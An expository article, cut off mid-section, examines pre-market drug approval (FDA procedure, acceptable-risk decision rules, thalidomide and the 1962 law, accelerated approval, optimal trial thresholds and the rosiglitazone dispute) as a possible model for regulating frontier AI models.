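# Pre-market approval as a model for governing AI: drug regulation, frontier models and disputed judgements of risk

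## What approval regulation is and what acceptable risk means

Under pre-market approval, a firm may not sell a product until a public authority has examined evidence about it and given permission. The best-known example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it in the United States. Nuclear regulators have a similar power over reactors. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have proposed extending the approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

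Pre-market approval rests on a judgement that a product's risk is acceptable, meaning worth taking given the benefits, the alternatives and who bears it. People who have read the same evidence often judge this differently, and much depends on how the regime handles their disagreement.

### Testing tied to a veto

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) complain that comparisons between drugs and AI have mostly relied on vague metaphors. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step.

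Much regulation either controls entry to a market or examines products and their producers, but not both. A government that requires only a fee or a completed form before a business opens controls entry but learns nothing about the product. As Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the FDA inspects food producers but does not approve most foods before sale.

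A quick way to tell approval regulation from similar forms of regulation is to ask whether a firm could lawfully sell a product after getting bad test results.

- **Registration or reporting:** yes, once it has filed the paperwork. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, made developers of certain large AI models report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on them.
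- **Audit:** yes. An outsider checks the firm's work, and a bad finding may bring embarrassment or penalties, but the auditor holds no veto.
- **Conformity assessment:** only if the product still meets the written standard. The EU's AI Act uses this method for high-risk systems. It comes before sale, which makes it the nearest relative of approval, but the test is whether the system matches the standard, and no regulator has to weigh trial data and decide whether the product is worth having.
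- **Liability:** yes, and the firm pays damages later if somebody is hurt and can prove it.
- **Recall:** yes, until the authority acts. American drug law began this way. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them once they were on the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug works came with the law of 1962.

These tools can be combined, and the FDA uses several of them. But the link between test and veto changes how firms behave. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would gather for its own purposes, so the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator prefers. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main cost of the system is these experiments, not the agency's decision. They add that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable firm has reason to stay on good terms with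 the agency that will rule on its next one.

### The path of a new drug

The sponsor is the firm that applies for approval and submits the evidence. It need not be the firm that discovered the drug. Sponsors start with many candidates, and the FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case, puts the number of potential new drugs in the tens of thousands. Sponsors drop most of these as problems appear. The sponsor runs the first tests, in the laboratory and in animals. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency's drug centre does not test drugs itself, apart from some limited research.

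Before giving the drug to people, the sponsor must file an Investigational New Drug application with the animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information, plans for the proposed studies and any results from earlier human use. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial go ahead or impose a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face unreasonable risk or because the application says too little about the risks. Holds are rare, but they give the FDA a veto long before the sponsor applies to sell the drug. In June 2026 the agency proposed a pilot scheme to speed up this step, in which sponsors would work with research institutions and submit their material in instalments (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026).

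Human testing then runs through phases. The figures below come from the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research.

| Phase | People | Length | Main purpose | Share moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose, acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of effect, more safety data | About 33% |
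| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population; most of the safety data | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand | After approval | Continued safety monitoring | – |

Multiplied together, those rates mean that only six or seven in every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3.

If a drug succeeds in clinical trials, its developer submits a New Drug Application to the FDA. According to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, the application contains everything from the animal studies to the Phase 3 results, along with the proposed label. The label is important because it fixes the use for which the FDA is judging the drug. The agency has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. If it does, its staff assess the studies, go over the label and inspect the factories. According to the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What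 is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?*, they then either approve the drug or send a complete response letter listing the deficiencies they found.

After approval, the sponsor still has postmarket duties, which are the studies, reports and restrictions that apply while a product is on sale. The FDA can order further trials and require changes to the label. For drugs with exceptional risks, it can also require guides for patients or limit distribution, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes.

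The amount of evidence required to show that a drug works has changed over time. The statute requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which the FDA historically took to mean two trials. A second trial guards against chance results, since an inert substance has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck and about a 0.06% chance of passing two (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). In 1997, Congress explicitly allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies supporting a new approval was one.

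In February 2026 two senior FDA officials went further. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that a single trial with confirmatory evidence would now be the norm. They argued that sponsors no longer test substances blindly, that laboratory evidence about how a drug works adds credibility, and that two badly designed trials prove little. This is a fair objection to the figures of 250 and 6, which describe only inert substances. The number of useless drugs approved also depends on how many reach the trial stage, which neither figure measures.

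Both men have since left the agency. In June 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which sets out how sponsors can rely on one trial. The draft does not explicitly adopt one trial as the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance*. In its public guide, the FDA still tells developers that they need two trials.

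### What "safe" means in drug law

The FDA may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective. A sponsor shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks under the conditions of use on the label. Hardly any useful drug would pass if "safe" meant that it did no serious harm. The FDA's guidance to companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), starts from the fact that all drugs can have adverse effects.

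The same drug with the same side effects can therefore be safe for one use and unsafe for another. FDA reviewers tolerate more risk when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when gentler treatments exist or when healthy people would take the drug for prevention. If a drug's risks outweigh its benefits, its sponsor can sometimes still win approval by lowering the dose or narrowing the label to the patients who gain most.

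The comparison also covers the whole population for whom the drug is intended. If the agency expects more harm than good across that group, and nobody can identify in advance who would benefit, it will refuse the drug even though some patients would willingly accept the risk. For some products, the agency also considers people outside the group. With opioid painkillers, for example, reviewers consider misuse and accidental exposure among people who were not prescribed the drug.

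### Facts and values in the same dispute

A judgement of acceptable risk combines an estimate of how large the risk is with a decision about whether it is worth bearing. Evidence bears on the estimate, but the decision depends on how much a benefit matters, whose harm counts and who gets to choose, so more data alone will not settle it.

FDA reviewers use a template that partly separates evidence from value judgements. For each topic (the condition, the existing treatments, the benefit, the risk and its management), one column holds the evidence and uncertainties and another holds the conclusions and reasons, so readers can see where the evidence stops. The separation is imperfect because "this trial was too small to trust" and "this side effect is too severe to accept" would both be conclusions, and only the second is about values.

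Real disputes over approval mix questions of fact with judgements about acceptable risk. The FDA recently rejected ivonescimab, a drug from Summit Therapeutics, for a group of lung cancer patients who had already had other treatment. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* lists the grounds. The factual ones were that the trial had not shown a statistically significant gain in survival, and that 93% of the events behind its main result occurred in China, which left doubt about whether the result applied to American patients. In the same rejection letter, the FDA also objected that the drug delayed the progression of the disease only modestly in relation to its added toxicity, which is a judgement about how much a delay is worth. A company could answer the two factual objections with a new trial and still be refused approval because of the third.

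Technical questions can also involve value judgements. In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose public vote does not bind the agency, voted 9–3 against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA's return to reliability* reports that the agency and the company disagreed over which statistical analysis plan to review and which endpoint (the outcome a trial measures) to focus on. The choice of analysis plan is mostly a matter of good statistics, because a firm that picks its method after seeing the data can find an effect that isn't there. The choice of endpoint involves a value judgement, because it partly determines what counts as helping a patient.

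People can be tempted to argue about data when they really disagree about values, because "the trial was flawed" sounds neutral, while "these extra months are not worth the side effects" sounds like something a regulator has no business telling a dying person. Conversely, someone who simply doubts the evidence may accuse the other side of not caring about patients. One test is whether the two sides would still disagree if each accepted the other's estimate of the risk. If they would, the dispute is about values.

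### The simplest decision rule

A little algebra makes that check exact. Suppose a product is either good or harmful. Let p be the probability that it is harmful, B the benefit if it is good, and H the harm if it is bad, with B and H in the same units. Rejecting the product yields nothing either way. Approving it yields, on average, (1 − p)B − pH. This is above zero when

p < B/(B + H).

So the regulator approves if p is below that limit. Estimating p is a factual question, while the limit depends on how one values the benefit B and the harm H. A false approval lets a harmful product through and causes H, while a false rejection keeps a good product out and loses B.

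Now take two experts who have read the same file. One puts the chance of harm at 0.02, the other at 0.3.

| Harm relative to benefit | Limit on p | Expert who says 0.02 | Expert who says 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = B | 0.5 | Approve | Approve |
| H = 9B | 0.1 | Approve | Reject |
| H = 99B | 0.01 | Reject | Reject |

The experts' fifteenfold disagreement about p affects the decision only if the harm is between about 2.3 and 49 times the benefit. When the harm is nine times the benefit, for example, they reach opposite decisions, and it is worth a lot of effort to find out which of them is right. They reach the same decision if harm and benefit are equal.

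People can disagree in the same way over values. Two officials who both put p at 0.2 will disagree if one thinks the harm is as large as the benefit and the other thinks it is nine times as large. Further testing of the risk will bring them to agree only if it moves p below 0.1 or above 0.5.

The rule is too simple to run an agency with, partly because it offers only approval or rejection, while a regulator can nearly always ask for more testing. If H is again 9B and a perfect test can reveal whether the product is harmful, the optimistic expert expects 0.80B from approving now and 0.98B from testing first, so she should accept the test if it costs less than 0.18B. The pessimist would reject the product today and get nothing, but with the test he expects 0.7B. Both should therefore want a test that costs less than 0.18B, even though they disagree about approval, and this is a large part of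 the case for compulsory testing.

Real tests are imperfect and slow, though, and the formula has no term for delay. People who would have benefited go without the product while the trial runs. The formula also doesn't distinguish a harm that stops when the product leaves the market from an irreversible one, although a regulator can take more risk with the first. And it adds up B and H as if they fell on the same people. A patient who takes a risky drug for his own disease is in a different position from someone harmed by another person's product, even if the totals match.

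### When p is hard to know

All this assumes that someone can estimate p. Trials do this well for common side effects. For rare ones, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit. If no serious event occurs among n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its frequency is about 3/n. This is because, if the true frequency is q, the chance of seeing no event in n patients is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is roughly 3/n.

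A Phase 3 trial of 3,000 people, the top of the FDA's usual range, can record no serious events and still be compatible with a rate of about 1 in 1,000 patients. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them could have a serious event. With 300 patients, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. These calculations are also optimistic, since they assume that later users resemble the trial's volunteers and that the investigators would have recognised any harm they saw. The FDA accepts that some uncertainty about rare harms is inevitable at approval, and this uncertainty is the main reason postmarket duties exist.

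Sometimes regulators can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded way to give them probabilities. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Drug regulators mostly avoid it because they know from decades of research where to look for harm. Liver damage, for example, has established measurements and statistics. Reactor regulators go further and set numerical limits on estimated accident risk. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do the same for frontier AI, and that doubt is central to their account of the conditions an approval regime needs. They also warn of a worse situation, in which people cannot even list the outcomes. In their example, financial supervisors ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but no scenario included a severe enough fall in house prices.

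Without a defensible p, the formula gives no answer, and the decision depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and nobody can show whether the true figure is above or below it. The product stays off the market if the sponsor has to prove that the figure is below the limit, but goes on sale if the regulator has to prove that it is above. Carpenter and Ezell caution against naively planning for the worst imaginable outcome instead, since imagining a catastrophe does not by itself justify the strictest response.

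### Five questions for any approval regime

Five questions bring out most of the differences between approval regimes that the formula cannot capture. They apply equally to drugs, reactors and AI models. For an ordinary new drug in the United States, the answers are as follows.

1. **What must someone show?** Substantial evidence that the drug works, and benefits that outweigh the risks for the use on the label.
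2. **Who must show it?** The sponsor, which runs the trials or pays for them. If the evidence is inconclusive, the sponsor loses.
3. **Who judges?** FDA staff, sometimes after an advisory committee has voted.
4. **What happens while the dispute lasts?** Before approval, the drug stays off the market, and in general only trial participants receive it. After approval the default flips, and the drug stays on sale until somebody acts.
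5. **How can anyone reverse the decision?** A sponsor can overturn a rejection by coming back with more data or a better argument. The FDA twice rejected Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma and then, as BioSpace reports, granted it accelerated approval in August 2026, which is approval on an early measure of benefit with later trials required to confirm it. To undo an approval, the agency can tighten the label, restrict distribution or take the drug off the market. That usually takes new evidence, which often arrives late. Of 85 postmarket study commitments attached to drugs approved in 2008, sponsors had fulfilled 26 five years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

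## Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law: who must prove what

Until 1962, a company could sell a new medicine in the United States without FDA approval, as long as it filed an application and the agency did not object in time. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, injured thousands of babies in the womb, nearly all of them outside the United States. Under the new law, a company could not sell a new drug if the evidence was inconclusive, and economists have argued ever since about the drawbacks of this change.

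### Silence as consent

The older law also followed a disaster. In 1937 a badly prepared medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed over 100 Americans, many of them children. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, points out that basic safety tests would have shown it was toxic, but no law required any. A year later Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe for its proposed use before selling it. The company did not have to show that the drug worked, so doctors and patients had to find that out themselves.

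Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, described the review procedure in an oral history for the FDA. Reviewers had 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. They could reject the application, or tell the company that it was incomplete and list what was missing. If they had no objection, or forgot the deadline, the application was approved automatically. Staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey had heard that one application was still approved by oversight.

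The law required the company to prove safety, but in practice a dozen or so medical officers, several of them working half-time, had to find specific faults in each application and list them in a letter before the deadline. If the evidence was inconclusive, a reviewer could hold up the application by saying so in time. Otherwise, the company could sell the drug.

### What Kelsey asked for

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal had sold thalidomide since 1957, at first without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Its American licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA on September 12, 1960, according to Warsh (2018). Kelsey had joined the agency six weeks earlier, and her supervisors gave her the file because they thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first assignment.

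A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each reviewed part of the application and found problems. The chemist, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so the fact that they survived huge doses might be weak evidence that it was safe for people. Kelsey reviewed the human evidence, about 30 doctors' reports. Most were closer to testimonials than to studies, and they did not support Merrell's claims for the drug. She asked for better ones. Merrell sent more material, the reviewers found that incomplete too, and the company resubmitted.

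Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and possibly irreversible tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety and told it to question every American investigator whose patients had used the drug for months. Merrell's representative went to Europe and reported that the problem was not very serious and might be due to poor diet, but Kelsey wanted documents.

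The nerve damage also led her to ask about pregnancy. A few months of the drug could harm an adult, and a fetus might be exposed for up to nine months. FDA doctors had also recently learned that the very young handle drugs badly. The antibiotic chloramphenicol, for example, had proved especially toxic to small babies because their livers could not break it down. Merrell had only one study in pregnant women, and it covered late pregnancy. The company would not run another, but it offered to warn on the label that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown.

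Merrell also argued that thalidomide would prevent suicides, because people killed themselves with barbiturates, the standard sleeping pills of the time, and it was very hard to do so with thalidomide. If the drug had been as harmless as it looked, keeping it off the market would have led to deaths. Kelsey accepted that the argument had some truth but thought it did not outweigh what nobody yet knew about the drug.

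On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing thalidomide because of reports linking it to birth defects. Kelsey was surprised, as she had not been thinking of missing arms and legs. She later said that her objections were theoretical, based mostly on the fact that "there was no evidence that it was safe". Strictly speaking, nobody rejected the application, although Javorsky writes that Kelsey did. The reviewers kept finding it incomplete until Merrell withdrew it in March 1962.

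Kelsey applied a rule about the burden of proof and did not predict the disaster. The same rule would have delayed a harmless sleeping pill for just as long.

### The toll, and the gap in the law

WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts the number of German babies with severe defects at more than 2,500. Javorsky gives an estimate of at least 10,000 children worldwide, besides many stillbirths and miscarriages. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, and in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete.

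The defects were extreme and the drug was popular, yet doctors took years to connect them. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a Grünenthal employee who took samples home to his pregnant wife. Their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956, before the drug had gone on general sale. A German investigator named Weicker later asked American hospitals whether they had seen the same deformities. Only Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had. According to Kelsey, Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he concluded that it could not be the cause. In fact it was not on sale there, and the difference between the two countries was strong evidence that the drug was responsible.

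Some of the American cases came from abroad, and the rest came from Merrell's trials. The company had given Kelsey the names of 30 or 40 investigators but had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 doctors. Its salesmen had told many of them that approval was close and that they needn't bother much with records. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental. When the news came from Germany, Merrell's first warning letter reached only the investigators named in the application, and the rest heard months later. The 1938 law had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies but had done little to control its use in testing.

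### What Congress changed in 1962

According to Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings in 1959 because he thought companies were charging high prices for new drugs that did little good. His bill stalled until thalidomide brought it enough votes, and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments then passed unanimously. Because the bill grew out of Kefauver's concern about ineffective drugs, the law is best known for requiring proof that drugs work, even though an unsafe drug prompted its passage.

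The amendments ended automatic approval and kept a new drug off the market until the FDA approved it, so delay now hurt the company instead of helping it. Under the old rule, Merrell could have sold thalidomide in late 1960 if Kelsey had been ill and nobody had covered for her.

The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works. This evidence had to come from well-controlled investigations, so testimonials like those in Merrell's file no longer counted. Before 1962, companies could sell a safe drug without showing that it worked, which left doctors to discover if it was useless. Now companies had to show that a drug did what they claimed, though not that it was better than existing treatments. Congress applied the standard to old drugs too, so companies could lose products they had sold for years.

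Finally, the FDA gained control over trials, which Kelsey thought was the greatest change of all. Companies now had to file an Investigational New Drug application before giving a drug to people. They also had to name their investigators and report alarming side effects at once, and a late amendment by Senator Jacob Javits required patients' consent. The old default partly survives in the review of these applications, because a trial may begin if the FDA does not act within 30 days. A lapse at this stage does less harm, since it exposes tens or hundreds of volunteers rather than the whole public.

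| | Under the 1938 law | After 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| What must someone show? | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| Who must show it? | The company, but the FDA had to object in time | The company |
| Who judges? | FDA reviewers, if they act | FDA reviewers |
| What happens during a dispute? | No sales while objections stand; loosely controlled testing | No sales; the FDA can stop trials |
| How can anyone reverse an approval? | The FDA can withdraw it, which Kelsey called tedious | The same, with lack of proof of effectiveness as a further ground |

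### Fewer new drugs

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs made of a single substance never sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman, an economist then at the University of California, Los Angeles, investigated how much of this fall the amendments had caused and whether patients were better off.

Peltzman built a model of how many new drugs companies would bring out each year, based on recent prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962 and then ran it forward as if the law had not changed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

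Fewer drugs might still be good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been fooled into prescribing worthless drugs before 1962, sales should have dropped as they learned better, but on average sales did not drop. He then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers, subtracted the money saved on bad ones, and got a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all drug purchases.

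Peltzman also checked this against expert opinion. State committees that chose drugs for public assistance programmes were no more likely to list a drug from after 1962 than one from before. The American Medical Association's evaluations were more favourable to the law. Its experts considered 8 of 80 drugs introduced in 1960–62 ineffective or unproven for some use, compared with 2 of 94 introduced in 1964–70. Peltzman acknowledged the difference but calculated that the money wasted on poor drugs was too small to change his result.

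Peltzman's weakest step is his assumption that nothing else changed. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, object that he counted the whole gap between forecast and reality as an effect of regulation. After the 1950s, researchers may have used up the easier discoveries. Better toxicology made testing more expensive with or without the FDA, and thalidomide frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told Congress that new drugs would have become scarcer even if the FDA's whole staff had "gone fishing" for a couple of years. The timing also weakens Peltzman's case, because the annual number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. He attributes that drop to weaker demand, using a model fitted to only 15 years of data.

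Britain is a better test because it had the same science and the same thalidomide scare. It began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. According to figures Peltzman cites, the United States introduced 1.13 new drugs for every British one in 1960–61, and 0.52 in 1966–71. British introductions fell too, partly because fewer American discoveries were arriving, so the ratio if anything understates the American decline. Grabowski and his colleagues also found that Britain's 1963 safety review had no statistically significant effect on the number of new drugs per pound spent on research, though they had only 11 years of data and could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the comparison suggests that regulation caused much of the American decline, and that it did so through the proof of effectiveness and the supervision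 of trials rather than the requirement to ask permission.

Critics in the 1970s called the result the "drug lag". Between 1963 and 1973, new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain while the FDA approved none, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation. Another Cato Institute article put the cost of developing a drug in 1976 at $24 million, at least ten times the early-1960s figure.

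Peltzman made a large omission by leaving out drug safety, so his 5 to 10% does not include the benefit of preventing another thalidomide. The knowledge that the trials produced is also hard to value. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies had to do the research to get them approved. Doctors have used that knowledge ever since, including knowledge about drugs that nobody would have tested properly under the 1938 law.

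### Errors that nobody sees

If the FDA approves a drug like thalidomide, people can identify the victims and find out who approved it. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins, brought photographs of affected children back from Germany and described her findings to a congressional committee.

A false rejection leaves hardly any trace. Someone with high blood pressure in 1970 might have died of a stroke that a British drug would have prevented, but the death certificate would list only a stroke, and neither the family nor the doctor would think of the FDA. Often nobody could identify the error even in principle, because a company that expects the trials to cost too much drops the drug early, leaving no data to show that it would have worked. Peltzman could estimate the number of missing drugs but could not identify them.

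President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the market, but a reviewer who approved a useful blood-pressure pill a year early would probably not receive similar recognition. An official who wants to avoid controversy therefore has good reason to ask for one more study.

The asymmetry isn't complete. Thalidomide's harm became visible because the defects were unusual. A drug that slightly raised the rate of a common illness could injure far more people without anyone noticing, since each case would look like any other. And people do notice delay when they are all waiting for the same product. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent economics paper that returns to the 1973 question, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

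### AIDS and the faster routes

In the 1980s, people with AIDS drew attention to the harm caused by waiting for drugs to be approved. AIDS had killed tens of thousands of Americans by 1988. Most people who had it were young, knew they were dying and knew which experimental drugs they wanted, and a drug that arrived in five years would be too late for them. In October 1988, about a thousand demonstrators led by the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They had studied the agency's procedures and made specific demands, such as earlier access to experimental drugs for people who could not join a trial.

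The FDA issued new rules that same month for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. A sponsor could now plan its trials with the agency from the start and seek approval after a larger Phase 2 trial, skipping Phase 3. The rules resulted from pressure for faster approvals by both the activists and the Reagan administration. In 1991 the agency approved the AIDS drug didanosine largely because it raised patients' counts of certain immune cells. The cell count was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about, in this case survival. The next year the FDA issued a general rule allowing approval based on surrogate endpoints, which was the start of accelerated approval.

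The accelerated approval rule moved part of the burden of proof to the period after approval. Under the 1962 law as the FDA had applied it, a company whose evidence was suggestive but incomplete had to wait. Now it could sell the drug while it gathered the rest, so patients bore more of the risk that the drug did not work. That risk was worth taking for someone with AIDS in 1991, but it is harder to justify for a patient who has other treatments or plenty of time.

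### How strict should the test be?

These faster routes changed which evidence the FDA accepted and how quickly it acted but, according to the agency's published descriptions, not how strong the statistical evidence had to be. A useless drug still had a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, whether the disease was mild or fatal. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that chance should be if it depended on the harm done by approving a useless drug and by rejecting an effective one.

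Their approach resembles the B/(B + H) rule, except that it sets the size and pass mark of the trial in advance. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, gives the details. Suppose N patients have the disease and the trial puts n people in each of two groups. Let c₁ be the harm to a patient who takes a useless drug with side effects, and c₂ the harm to a patient who goes without a drug that works. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a good one fails. If the drug is equally likely to be good or useless, the expected harm is

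½ × (αNc₁ + nc₁) + ½ × (βNc₂ + γnNc₂).

The first bracket covers a useless drug, which harms the public if it passes and harms the n volunteers who take it whether or not it passes. The second covers a good drug, which patients lose if it fails and have to wait for while the trial runs. The constant γ sets how heavily that wait counts. At the chosen value, every thousand people per group add 4% of the harm of rejecting the drug outright. The method picks the trial size and pass mark that minimize the total, which excludes company profits and the cost of running the trial.

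The paper measures c₂ with a score between 0 and 1 that combines American deaths and disability from each disease in 2010. It sets c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, based on data on the side effects of medical treatment in general. These are some of the results in the 2015 version.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | People per group | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
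| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the standard 2.5% is much too strict for the first and somewhat too lenient for the second. For a patient with pancreatic cancer, missing a good drug is about ten times as bad as taking a useless one (0.71/0.07), so it makes sense to accept many useless drugs to avoid missing a good one.

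The best α for HIV is almost exactly the standard 2.5%, which looks odd after the protests of 1988. But the severity scores reflect the treatments available in 2010, when HIV had become manageable for most Americans with access to drugs. A score from 1988 would presumably have been far higher, and the best α far looser. The right threshold for a disease becomes stricter as treatments improve, and a single fixed number cannot allow for that.

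The results depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the assumed chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% raises the best α from 27.9% to 51.2%, at which point a useless drug would be more likely to pass than to fail. Even 50% may be too high, since only 25–30% of drugs get through Phase 3, although some effective drugs fail by chance. A lower starting probability would call for a stricter test. Using one value of c₁ for every disease is also crude, because the side effects of a cancer drug can be much worse than those of the average treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board including patients could estimate the two harms, while FDA officials would make the final decision.

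The formula also takes the supply of drugs as given, although companies choose what to test partly by looking at the approval threshold. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) analyses this problem using a trial cost of $200 million, and suggests that the FDA might relax its threshold for less lucrative drugs. A company that knows its drug is useless, and cares only about its average return, will run a trial if α times the profit from approval exceeds the trial's cost. With α at 2.5%, the profit would have to be over $8 billion. At 27.9%, about $720 million would be enough, so a looser threshold for pancreatic cancer, which already accepts a higher risk of approving useless drugs, could also lead companies to test more of them. Requiring a second trial would discourage such companies. If they ran it only after the first succeeded, with α at 2.5% in both,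 the profit would have to be more than $300 billion.

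## Rosiglitazone: two regulators reach opposite decisions on disputed evidence

Once the FDA has approved a drug, the drug stays on the market if the evidence of harm is inconclusive. From 2007 many researchers suspected that rosiglitazone, a diabetes pill that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, caused heart attacks, but nobody could prove it or rule it out. On September 23, 2010, after reviewing nearly the same studies, the FDA restricted the drug, while the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, recommended taking it off the market.

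### Approval on blood sugar

People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood, which over years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. They also have more heart attacks and strokes than other people. Rosiglitazone makes the body respond better to insulin. In 26-week trials it lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months, by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for AVAGLIM* (2010), which covers a pill combining rosiglitazone with another drug.

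HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint. Four European regulators defend its use in *Rosiglitazone: a European regulatory perspective* (Blind, Dunder and colleagues, 2010), because good evidence links lower blood sugar to less damage in the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys. They concede that the evidence is much weaker for heart attacks and strokes. A drug can also lower blood sugar while harming the heart in some other way, and HbA1c would not reveal that harm.

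The early trials contained two warnings. *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris* (Nissen, 2013) reports that the drug raised LDL cholesterol by 18.6% on average. Patients taking it also had more ischaemic events, which happen when the heart gets too little blood. The hazard ratio, which compares their rate of events with that of the comparison group, was 1.8. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 3.6, so the result was compatible with anything from a slight reduction in risk to more than a tripling.

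These trials were far too small to settle the question. In a trial with two equal groups, precision depends on the number of events, and the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly 2/√d, where d is the number of events in both groups together. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 40% increase in heart attacks, investigators need

d = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.4)² ≈ 277 heart attacks.

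If 0.6% of patients have a heart attack during the trial, the trial would need about 46,000 volunteers, compared with the 3,000 in a large Phase 3 trial.

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in May 1999 as a first treatment for diabetes. The European committee rejected it that October, with some members dissenting, and the company appealed. In March 2000 the committee accepted it only for patients whose existing pills were not working well enough, and barred it for anyone with heart failure. It also made the company promise to run a long trial of the drug's effects on the heart.

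The FDA was sometimes more cautious than European regulators, as *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA* (Pouwels and van Grootheest, 2012) shows. In 2001 the FDA refused to approve rosiglitazone for use with insulin because of the risk to the heart, and asked for longer trials. It approved the combination in 2003 without those trials, although its reviewers still thought the risk was higher. In 2007 the FDA warned doctors against the combination, while the EMA removed its ban on it.

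### Pooling 42 trials

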